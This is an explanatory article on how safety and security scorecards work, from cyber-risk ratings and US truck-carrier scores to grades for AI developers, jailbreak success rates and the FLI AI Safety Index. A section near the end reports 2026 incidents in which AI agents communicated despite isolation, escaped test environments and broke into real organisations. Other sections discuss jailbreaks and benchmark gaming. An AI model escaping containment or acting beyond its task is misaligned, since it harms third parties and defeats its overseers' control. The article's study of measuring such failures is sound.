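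The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% rate. At 0.1%, nearly 99% of F-graded firms would get through the year without a breach, but at 5%, only 31% would. At 13.8% a year, and if each year is independent, an F-graded firm has about a 52% chance of at least one breach in five years, compared with 5% for an A-graded firm. The same rating can therefore be more useful to an insurer than to a purchasing manager. The insurer covers thousands of firms and can charge the F-graded ones more without knowing which of them will claim, while the manager has to decide about one supplier.

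The ratio also covers only some kinds of breach. SecurityScorecard left out breaches caused by employee theft, stolen laptops and accidental disclosure, which is reasonable, since a scan of a company's servers can hardly detect those risks. But such breaches also harm customers. If they affected another 2% of firms in each grade every year, the total risk would be 3% for an A and 15.8% for an F, and the ratio would fall from 13.8 to about 5.

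### Infected machines as a substitute for breaches

Academic researchers have often chosen an outcome that is easier to count. Edwards and colleagues used botnet infections, which largely solves the problem of undisclosed breaches because outsiders can observe the infections themselves. However, an infected office laptop is much less harmful than the theft of a customer database.

A study using BitSight's data tested some of the components of a rating rather than the rating itself. File sharing over BitTorrent, which often carries malicious software, had by far the strongest rank correlation with infections per employee, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. The correlations for badly configured encryption, faulty certificates and risky services open to the internet were between 0.14 and 0.18. These are statistically significant with so many organisations,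 but a buyer who ranked suppliers by any one of them would do only slightly better than chance.

According to the researchers' model, organisations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't, other things being equal. But that figure is for an organisation that shares one file per employee, which is extremely rare. Of the organisations that shared any files, 90% shared fewer than 0.02 per employee, and at 0.02 the model gives about a twelvefold difference.

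Edwards and colleagues compared every pair of 22 industries and found that the distribution of infections differed in 63% of the pairs. A separate model for each industry fitted the data better than a single model for all of them, and only file sharing had a consistent relationship with infections across industries. In real estate, risky services seemed to go with fewer infections, though the evidence for this was weaker. Most ratings use a single set of weights for all companies, so they will fit some industries badly.

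The study shows that networks with more warning signs also tend to have more infections. It doesn't strictly test whether the signs predict infections, because the researchers averaged both over the same year. An organisation could have caught its infections in January and started sharing files in March.

Hanad and colleagues cite a study by Keskin and others (2021) that compared several rating firms and found substantial disagreement about the same companies. This disagreement limits how accurate the ratings can be, even before anyone compares them with breaches. If two equally accurate raters have scores that correlate at 0.5, and their errors are unrelated, each rater's scores correlate with the companies' true security at only √0.5, or about 0.7. If their errors are related, because neither can see inside the network, the correlation with true security is lower.

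Hanad and colleagues also summarise a review of research on measuring cyber risk, in which Woods and Böhme (2021) concluded that signals visible from outside can be useful, but that their link to risk is indirect and depends on how the measurement is designed. That seems true of the botnet results too. The evidence supports using a rating to decide which suppliers to question first, but not treating the gap between a B and a C as a known difference in the chance of a breach.

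### Half a million trucking companies

Truck safety offers a better test, because crashes are more common than breaches and much harder to hide. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates carriers, the American companies that run large trucks and buses. Crashes involving these vehicles averaged about 125,000 a year between 2009 and 2012, with about 4,100 deaths a year, according to GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). FMCSA can't investigate all of the more than 500,000 carriers, so since 2010 it has used its Safety Measurement System to choose which ones to investigate.

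The system works much like a vulnerability scorecard. Inspectors stop vehicles at the roadside and record each violation, from bald tyres to missing paperwork. At the time of GAO's audit there were about 800 kinds of violation, each with a severity weight from 1 (illegal parking, for example) to 10 (reckless driving). For every carrier, the agency added up the weighted violations of the past two years in six categories, counting recent ones more, and divided by the number of inspections or by the number of vehicles adjusted for mileage. A seventh category covered past crashes. The agency then ranked each carrier from 0 to 100 (worst) against others with a similar amount of data. A carrier above a set threshold in a category could expect a warning letter or an investigation, and one with several bad results counted as "high risk".

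GAO's auditors rebuilt the whole score calculation and applied it to the records of nearly 315,000 carriers up to December 2009. They then counted crashes over the following 18 months, so no crash in the outcome could have affected a score. Few tests of security ratings clearly meet this requirement.

The system successfully identified a dangerous group of carriers. The 7,201 high-risk carriers had 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles in those 18 months, about two and a half times the average for all the carriers in the analysis. But in two categories, carriers above the threshold had lower crash rates than those below it. For drug and alcohol violations, the rates were 3.2 crashes per 100 vehicles above the threshold and 5.2 below it. For driver fitness, which covers licences, training and medical certificates, they were 2.9 and 3.9.

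The individual violations were even less informative. For 593 of the roughly 750 rules the auditors examined, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, which was too little data to tell whether breaking the rule led to crashes. Thirteen rules had some association with crashes in at least half of the auditors' tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable association in all of them. This problem is probably worse for vulnerability scorecards, because there are hundreds of thousands of CVEs and attackers use few of them.

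### One truck and three violations

About two-thirds of the carriers in GAO's analysis had fewer than four vehicles, and a violation rate based on a handful of inspections can vary widely by chance. Suppose two carriers each have a 20% chance of a violation at any inspection. The one inspected five times has a 26% chance of showing a violation rate of 40% or more, double its true rate, while the one inspected a hundred times has almost no chance of doing so.

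GAO found that this noise counted heavily against small companies. Among carriers with a score for unsafe driving, 96% of those with one vehicle were above the threshold, compared with 10% of those with 51 to 100 vehicles. The agency replied that it expected this, because a small carrier that has had the several violations needed to get a score has already shown risky behaviour. That is partly right, but requiring several violations makes the score very unstable. A one-truck company with two violations had too little data for the agency to act on, yet a third violation, however minor, would probably put it straight above the threshold.

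The auditors then tried a stricter rule, which scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk carriers | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share that later crashed | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Crashes by these carriers | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

GAO presented the rise from 39% to 67% as a sign that the alternative identified risky carriers more reliably. Much of the rise probably reflects carrier size instead. At about 8.3 crashes per 100 vehicles, a carrier with one truck has an 8% chance of a crash in the period and a carrier with 20 trucks has an 81% chance, if crashes are independent. If a method leaves out most small carriers, a larger share of the carriers it flags will therefore crash, even if it is no better at telling careful drivers from dangerous ones. The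 carriers flagged under the alternative had slightly fewer crashes per vehicle.

There is still a case for GAO's version, because investigators visit companies rather than individual trucks, and its high-risk carriers averaged 3.8 crashes each, compared with 1.8 under the agency's method. However, only 14% of carriers would have received any score, half as many as before. The Department of Transportation told GAO that it had substantive disagreements with the analysis, and in 2015 FMCSA repeated the department's concerns about how GAO had measured success.

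The outcome data also had gaps. States reported some crashes late and differed in how readily their inspectors wrote up violations. More than half of the carriers had not reported their mileage. Even so, the crash record was far more complete than any public list of breaches.

### The model the regulator turned down

In December 2015 Congress ordered a review of the system by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. It also made FMCSA remove freight carriers' rankings from its public website, though bus companies' rankings stayed up. The reviewers approved of the basic approach but wanted the agency to develop "a more statistically principled" version within two years and adopt it if it performed well (National Academies, *New Report Finds FMCSA’s Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound*, 2017).

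The version they had in mind uses item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. It treats each exam question as evidence about an ability that nobody can observe directly. For trucks, the hidden quantity is how unsafe a carrier is, θ, and each rule takes the place of a question. In a common form of the model, the probability that an inspector finds a given violation is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

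Here b reflects how rare the violation is, and a reflects how sharply it separates safe carriers from unsafe ones. With a = 2 and b = 1, an average carrier (θ = 0) has a 12% chance of the violation and an unsafe one (θ = 1) has a 50% chance, so finding it is informative. With a = 0.2 and the same b, the chances are 45% and 50%, so finding it gives very little information. The data determine a and b, so nobody has to use judgement to give one violation a 7 and another a 4.

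The reviewers' full report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), argued that the model would make the system more transparent, could adjust for differences between states and seasons, and would let severity weights change over time. Security researchers have used the same theory. Hanad and colleagues mention that Noroozian and others combined several records of abuse to estimate how secure different internet providers were.

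The model is based on which violations tend to occur together, not on which ones lead to crashes, so somebody still has to test its scores against crashes. Some causes of crashes never appear in a list of violations. The reviewers noted that drivers who are better paid, or who aren't paid by the mile, have fewer crashes, and asked the agency to look into collecting data on pay and staff turnover.

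FMCSA built the model and then rejected it for several reasons, which it explains in *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023). The model mostly picked out small carriers with few inspections. In the unsafe driving category, it picked carriers with much lower crash rates than those the existing system picked, because it took no account of mileage or fleet size. It took four weeks to run instead of two days. A carrier couldn't calculate its own result or find out which violations had worsened it.

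Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Modellers could probably have included mileage, and a slow program can usually be made faster. The agency was also judging a rival to its own system. But it reported that the new model gave similar results to the old one when it applied its existing minimum data requirements and peer groups to the new model. This suggests that the main limit was the scarcity of data on each carrier, which a better formula can't fix.

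The complaint about transparency reflects a disagreement over what transparency means. A statistician considers the model more transparent because its weights come from data by a published method, while the owner of three trucks wants a score he can work out himself and that shows him what to repair. The agency had good reason to prefer the owner's definition, since it wants carriers to respond to their scores.

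### Severity weights that hardly mattered

FMCSA kept its own system and proposed to simplify it. *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) describes the final plan, which merges 973 violations into 116 groups so that a carrier no longer scores worse because an inspector wrote up one fault in several ways. The plan also moves drug and alcohol violations, which had been too rare to identify dangerous carriers, into the unsafe driving category.

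The plan replaces the severity scale of 1 to 10 with a scale of 1 or 2. Several trade groups objected that this would blur the difference between serious and trivial violations. The agency answered that, in its analysis, recording that a violation had happened mattered more than giving each violation its own weight, because badly run carriers have violations of every kind. With the simpler weights, the carriers it would single out still had a crash rate 39% above the national average. With all the changes together, the carriers singled out had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally. Their rate was also about 10% higher than that of the carriers the current system selects.

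This is the best evidence so far for counting as a measure of diligence. If a long list of faults mainly shows that a fleet is neglected, a fine scale of severity adds little. The same may be true of unpatched computers, but assuming so would be risky. One critical flaw on an exposed server can be the whole cause of a breach, as it nearly was at Equifax, while a truck crash usually depends more on the driver's everyday habits.

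The overhaul of FMCSA's scores has been slow. Overdrive's *FMCSA to move ahead with revamped CSA scores* reported that a later notice would set the launch date, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still listed the overhaul among changes to come. The agency's manual, *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), still used the old categories in June 2026, nine years after the National Academies' review.

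### Would a better score make a company safer?

A score can predict harm well and still be a poor guide to preventing it. In an invented example, 100 careful companies each have a 2% yearly risk of a breach, and 100 careless companies each have a 10% risk. Outdated encryption, which has no effect on risk in this example, is used by 80 of the careless companies and 20 of the careful ones. The 100 companies that use it will average 8.4 breaches a year in total and the other 100 will average 3.6, so outdated encryption appears to more than double the risk. But if a careless company updates its encryption and changes nothing else, its risk stays at 10%.

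Sohval warns that correlation isn't causation, and Edwards and colleagues think that bad settings and infections mostly share a cause, which they call security immaturity. They make a partial exception for file sharing, because the shared files may carry the infection. Blocking file sharing therefore probably makes a company safer, but renewing an expired certificate may only improve its score.

A randomised trial could test whether raising a company's rating makes it more secure. An insurer could offer a random half of its poorly rated clients free help with the repairs that would raise their ratings most. It would then compare the two halves' claims over the next two years, counting companies that ignored the offer with those that accepted it. Claims would be a better measure than press reports because a company has a reason to tell its insurer about a breach that it would hide from the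 public. If ratings rose but claims didn't fall, the rating would be a sign of security that companies can improve without becoming more secure.

The trial would have to be large. If 5% of the clients without help had a breach in the two years, and the help lowered this to 4%, the insurer would need about 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.8%, it would need about 35,000 in each. The American spam experiment included 7,919 organisations in total, so the smaller trial is realistic for a big insurer or a group of them. A third group could get the same amount of help, but security engineers would choose its repairs without using the rating. Comparing its claims with those of the group that followed the rating would show whether the rating leads companies to the right repairs.

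The truck regulator could do this more cheaply, since it already has the scores, the crash records and a standard response. It sent 24,126 warning letters in the 2012 financial year. If it had delayed the letters for a random tenth of the carriers just above the threshold, comparing the two groups' later crashes would have shown whether warnings prevent crashes. Such a trial would also correct an error in the existing tests: a carrier that drives more carefully after a warning will have fewer crashes than its score predicted, so the better the warnings work, the less accurate the score appears.

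## Security ratings and counted failures at AI developers

AI developers receive two kinds of grade based on counts. Security firms scan them from outside, as they scan banks and retailers, and count weak settings and leaked passwords. Other organisations test the AI models and count how often a model does something it should refuse. Rating firms have compared their scores with later breaches across thousands of ordinary companies, but there are too few large AI developers to do the same for them. For now, the main way to judge these scorecards is to look at what they measure.

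### OpenAI's D and its 1,140 incidents

Cybernews, a security news site, publishes the Business Digital Index, which grades companies' security on what researchers can learn from outside the company. MadTechMag's *Cybernews Business Digital Index reveals major shortcomings in corporate customer data security* (2024) lists the seven areas the index covers: software updates, web security, email protection, the reputation of a company's systems, encryption settings, hosting and past breaches.

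Cybernews examined ten leading providers of language models and gave half of them an A, according to TechRound. OpenAI got a D and Inflection AI an F. All ten had weaknesses in the encryption of their web traffic. At Perplexity AI, 35% of staff were using passwords that had appeared in earlier breaches.

The index also recorded 1,140 incidents at OpenAI, the most of any provider. The headline of Tech.co's *Study* described these as more than 1,000 breaches of OpenAI. But ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk*, a second-hand account, explains that most were stolen login details, typically taken by malware on users' own devices. These thefts can do harm, since people type confidential things into chatbots, but they don't require any flaw in OpenAI's systems. They also increase with the number of users. If malware steals the login of one user in 500,000, a service with 500 million users will have 1,000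 stolen logins and one with five million will have ten, even if both are equally secure.

Cybernews also graded 52 of the 60 most visited AI tools in February 2025, a sample that Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) describes. Security Magazine's *Data Security Risk* (2025) reports that 84% had a past breach. Both 84% and 85% are consistent with 44 of the 52 tools. A third of the tools got an A and 41% got a D or an F. If 84% had a breach and 33% had an A, at least 17% had both, so an A in this index doesn't mean that a company has kept intruders out.

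Cybernews has since ranked 500 AI companies on "trustworthiness", combining scores for security, organisational transparency, data privacy and public perception. A company with a total above 75 counts as a leader. Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* reports that the companies averaged 32 out of 100 for security and 90 for organisational transparency, which was high largely because basic corporate information is public. If the four scores had equal weight, a company with 32 for security and 90 for each of the others would total 75.5 and count as a leader.

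Cybernews earns commissions when readers buy security software through links on its site, so it benefits when they worry about security. The rating firms have a more direct interest. SecurityScorecard's *OpenAI Inc Security Rating* attributes about 1,000 internet addresses to OpenAI, and 656 companies follow the rating. The same page offers companies a badge to show to prospective customers and promotes the firm's paid services. UpGuard, a competitor, rates OpenAI from its "external attack surface" and offers a free trial to readers who want a more detailed assessment. All three businesses gain if customers treat a scan from outside as a measure of security in general, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

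### Working keys in public code

For its *Exposure Report*, the cloud security company Wiz looked for secrets that AI companies had leaked on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a private service, and programmers sometimes leave them by accident in code they publish. Wiz checked the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except for the few with no presence on GitHub. It found verified secrets from 65% of the companies it checked.

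Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners tend to skip, such as deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. One of the companies with a leak had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub. The method is thorough, but the 65% figure isn't adjusted for company size, which puts companies with more staff at a disadvantage.

It also treats very different leaks alike. At one company, which Wiz doesn't name, a leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private AI models, and other keys exposed the data used to train many of them. A company that leaked a key to a minor service would count the same. But the first case shows that an outside search can sometimes find a route to an AI developer's most valuable files.

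Wiz sells tools for finding such problems and ends its report by offering a demonstration. Google, which competes with several companies on the Forbes list, agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. Since Wiz verified the secrets, these interests are more likely to have affected how it presented the leaks than whether the leaks existed.

### Who could steal the model?

The most valuable files at a frontier AI developer are its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

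| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

A security rating adds up findings, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. RAND's levels mostly don't allow this. A developer with excellent defences against nine routes to its weights and none against the tenth might average 90%, but a capable thief will use the tenth. RAND's report describes dozens of routes, including bribing employees and physically accessing machines. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running programmes to detect disloyal staff.

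An outside scan can detect almost none of this. None of the ten areas in SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (2025) specifically covers who inside a company can copy a file. A customer can still learn something from a bad result, and much more than from a good one. A company whose staff reuse stolen passwords is unlikely to stop a criminal syndicate, but a company with clean web servers could be at SL1 or SL4.

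In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scored seven AI developers on their safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 5% for preparing for extreme security, Anthropic 3% and the other five zero. These scores are consistent with Cybernews's five As, because defending a website is much easier than keeping model weights from a determined state. AI Lab Watch judged the developers from outside, so it may have missed defences that some of them kept secret.

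RAND's measure is more relevant than a scan but much harder to apply, because an assessor needs access to the developer's buildings, staff and internal systems, and publishing the details could help a thief. The assessor could hire a team to try to steal a worthless file that the developer protects exactly as it protects its weights, then publish only the level that the defences reached. However, a failed theft would be evidence only about attackers of similar ability to that team.

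### From answers to a grade

Grades for AI models avoid the problem of access, because anyone who can send a model a prompt can test it. The best documented is AILuminate (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), from the industry association MLCommons. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate.

The tester sends a chatbot thousands of prompts that try to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses. A group of language models, each trained for the purpose, judges whether each response violates a written standard, and people rate a small share of the responses to check these automated judges. The share of responses that violate the standard is the violation rate:

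violation rate = violating responses / prompts

MLCommons then compares this rate with that of a reference system it built from openly available models and converts the result into one of five grades.

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
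| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Maple, an invented chatbot, gives 96 violating responses to 12,000 prompts, a rate of 0.8%. If the reference system's rate is 2%, Maple's is 0.4 times as high, which earns it a Very Good. It would get a Good with 120 violations and would need fewer than 12 for an Excellent.

Mistakes by the automated judges can change a chatbot's grade even when the judges' error rates are the same for every chatbot. If the judges miss 20% of the violating responses and wrongly flag 1% of the acceptable ones, Maple's measured rate will be 1.63% and the reference system's 2.58%. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.63, and Maple's grade drops to Good. With the same judges, a chatbot that never violated the standard would have a measured rate of 1% and couldn't get an Excellent. Nearly all the responses are acceptable, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them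 produces many false alarms.

A useless chatbot that refused every request would have no violations and earn the top grade. The grade also doesn't account for how many people use a chatbot. At Maple's rate, ten thousand prompts like those in the test would produce about 80 violating responses, and ten million would produce about 80,000. AILuminate also provides separate results for each hazard, which are more useful to an organisation choosing a chatbot because a bank and a mental health charity face different risks.

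The number of prompts matters too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs RiskRubric, which grades AI models from A to F. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), RiskRubric launched with more than 1,000 prompts to test reliability and more than 200 adversarial prompts, designed to make a model misbehave. If a model fails none of 200 adversarial prompts, its true failure rate could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 200 about 13% of the time. RiskRubric combines security with five other qualities, including reputation, in a single score. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has since announced a new scoring model meant to make its assessments easier to check.

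### Secret questions and single questions

A developer that knew all the prompts in a test could train its model to refuse those and little else. MLCommons therefore lets developers use one set of practice prompts freely, but keeps a second set hidden and bases official results on it. If Maple violated the standard on 0.1% of the practice prompts and 0.8% of the hidden ones, its developer would probably have trained it too narrowly on the practice set.

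Hidden prompts may not stay secret, because a developer could record them when a tester sends them to a chatbot running on the developer's computers. MLCommons can forbid this, but replacing the prompts regularly is safer. Training a model on similar questions in all 12 categories would also raise its grade, and that would be a real improvement if the model learned to handle the hazards in general.

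The developers of the benchmark's first version, released in 2024, kept a list of problems that could give readers a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of that list. It records ways benchmarks can mislead and the available remedies, and scores benchmarks on them. Few scorecards in this field publish a test's weaknesses beside its results, but a security rating firm could easily do so.

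AILuminate's most important limit is that each test consists of one prompt and one response. A person who wants dangerous instructions can split the request into a series of innocent-looking questions, or keep arguing after a refusal. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover hazards that emerge over a long conversation. Version 1.0 was also only in English, and it examined what chatbots wrote but not what they did with tools such as a web browser.

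Models also handle ordinary prompts more safely than jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat their safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate under standard use, but that every model tested became less safe under jailbreaks. The standard ratings describe what a careless or curious user is likely to see, and the jailbreak results describe what a determined user can get.

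### Why a 2% and a 64% can describe the same model

Testers usually report jailbreak results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make a model do what it should refuse. The rate depends as much on the tester as on the model. The table shows an invented model that gives a usable answer to a harmful request 2% of the time and some kind of answer, often a worthless one, 10% of the time. In this example, every request has the same chance of success and repeated attempts are independent.

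| Attempts per request | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A usable harmful answer | 2% |
| 1 | Any answer that isn't a refusal | 10% |
| 50 | At least one usable harmful answer | 64% |
| 50 | At least one answer that isn't a refusal | 99% |

The formula for the last two rows is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. All four figures are correct. The first could suit a company worried about occasional misuse, and the third could suit a government worried about a patient attacker. But a newspaper that compared one developer's 2% with another's 64% would be comparing the testers' methods rather than the developers' security.

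Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure comparable quantities, with the same kind of attacker, harmful request and success, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately. They liken comparing rates that measure different things to comparing survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one. A larger sample can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

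Models with the same success rate on one attempt can differ greatly after fifty. Suppose one model always answers a tenth of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another has a 10% chance of answering any of them. Both score 10% on a single attempt, but after 50 attempts per request, the first still scores 10% and the second scores over 99%. An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests that this difference matters in practice. They tested 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts became far more varied.

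Repeated attempts also multiply a judge's mistakes. If an automated judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, and the tester counts a request as successful if any of 50 attempts is marked a success, a model that refuses everything will get an attack success rate of about 40%. Some judges are cruder and only search the response for particular words.

Using the same prompts helps make jailbreak success rates comparable, but it isn't enough. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices about attempts, judges and how to combine results can change the conclusions drawn from a single benchmark. Its attacks range from translating a request into another language to automated searches for wording that works, and these require very different amounts of computing and skill. A success rate should therefore be reported with at least the attacker's budget, the number of attempts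 and the definition of success. A developer that keeps all three constant can fairly compare its own models from year to year, which may be the best use of the measure.

### When the agents left the test

The incidents of 2026 are a hard test of what all these scorecards cover. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running programs) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber-security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI had supposedly isolated about 1,200 agents from one another, but they communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic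 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In both cases, the agents went beyond their task and the test environment failed to contain them. OpenAI also did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

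| Scorecard | Would it have registered the weakness beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Outside security ratings | Almost certainly not. They examine public servers, not test environments |
| Count of CVEs | No. A badly configured test is not a flaw in published software |
| AILuminate | No. It judges single text responses |
| Attack success rate | Only if the tester gave agents tools and watched for actions outside the task |
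| RAND's security levels | Partly. Strict isolation and monitoring would help, but the levels concern thieves |
| Expert report cards | Possibly, if reviewers asked how the developer contains its agents and got accurate answers |

The CVE row partly reflects company policy. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its own servers, and it assigns none to misconfigurations. This is sensible, because customers use CVEs to learn what to patch, and they can't patch OpenAI's servers. But a count of OpenAI's CVEs would leave out most of what could go wrong inside the company.

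Most attack success rates measure how a model holds up when somebody attacks it. In the July incident, nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, so resistance to malicious users would not have been enough to prevent it. Expert-graded report cards, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), can at least cover containment, though they depend heavily on what developers disclose.

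An outside scan was more likely to detect a weakness at Hugging Face, the victim, than at OpenAI, the developer. A year before the attack, a security expert quoted by Security Today had cited Hugging Face as an example of how a single blind spot can undo months of security planning. The expert was giving a general warning, not predicting the attack, and OpenAI could not have learned anything about its own tests from it.

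A scorecard for containment would have to measure it directly. Independent testers could record what share of a developer's test environments let an agent reach the internet without permission, how often agents try to leave, and how many hours staff take to notice. A trial with too few runs could miss rare escapes. If an agent leaves its environment in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 200 runs has an 82% chance of showing no escapes. A developer that then carries out 5,000 runs will almost certainly have at least one.

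### Penalties for honesty

Counting past incidents doesn't require anyone to predict the weakness, but the count depends on how incidents are found. The AI Index Report compares two public collections. The AI Incident Database, in which human editors review each submission, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages, and it recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The difference comes largely from these methods. The AI Incident Database also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, so a famous developer will probably have more of its failures on record than an obscure one.

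Neither total shows whether AI has become more dangerous per use. A 55% rise in incidents would mean a lower rate of harm if people used AI twice as much, and a higher one if they used it 20% more. A fair score for a developer would divide its incidents by some measure of use, such as hours of agent activity. Developers rarely publish such figures.

Counts of disclosed incidents, like counts of software flaws, make developers look worse the harder they search, and also the more they disclose. Suppose two developers, Pine and Yew, each have ten serious incidents in a year. Pine reviews its old tests, finds eight of the incidents and publishes all eight. Yew finds three and publishes one. Judged by published incidents, Pine looks eight times as dangerous as Yew. Anthropic's disclosure covered tests going back to April, so a developer that never reviewed its old records might have had nothing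 to report.

Outsiders sometimes reveal incidents whether or not the developer wants them to, as Hugging Face did. A scorer could compare these with the incidents a developer discloses itself. If outsiders revealed most of a developer's known incidents, the developer is probably looking too little or hiding too much. With only a handful of incidents a year, though, this comparison would be suggestive at best.

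The same problem affects reports of flaws, meaning weaknesses or bad behaviour found before they cause serious harm. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and asks developers to run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal threats. It also calls for a way to pass reports to every affected company, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. If these proposals succeed, developers will receive many more reports, so a scorecard that deducted points for each report would give them a reason to oppose the proposals.

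A better scorecard would grade developers on whether they have a working address for reports of flaws, how quickly a person replies, and how long repairs take. Wiz's experience suggests that AI companies differ widely in how they handle reports. Almost half of its attempts to warn companies about leaked secrets either didn't reach them or got no response, while LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. A developer could still improve its figures by sending automatic replies or closing reports too early, so the scorer would need to ask the people who sent the reports whether the flaws were fixed.

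## Letter grades for AI developers' safety practices

Scans and prompt tests don't show some of what makes an AI developer safe or dangerous, such as who inside the company can stop a release. The best-known report card that tries to judge such things is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute released the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July 2026 and still listed it as current in early December.

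The index bases its grades on judgments about a developer's practices, not on a count of defects. A developer could therefore fix every known flaw in its software without changing its grade, or get a lower grade because its managers can overrule its safety staff.

### How seven reviewers arrive at a grade

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which the institute sorts into six domains.

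| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside experts can test a model before its release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable danger thresholds trigger specific responses | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | A plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
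| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Reporting serious incidents to governments | B+ |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a 35-question survey. They arranged the evidence in tables with one column per company. Under biological and chemical risk, for instance, Anthropic's column describes tests by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, while Mistral's reads "Not Mentioned".

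Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They included professors of machine learning, specialists in AI governance and the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains close to their expertise. The institute supplied a written standard for each grade but let reviewers decide how much each indicator should count. It averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

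The domains count equally toward the overall score, so an indicator usually counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators makes up 1/60.

### OpenAI's missing 0.02 points

The table gives the overall results in the report's order, with the scores from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for comparison. (An AFP story in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* has Z.ai and DeepSeek the wrong way round.)

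| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
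| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

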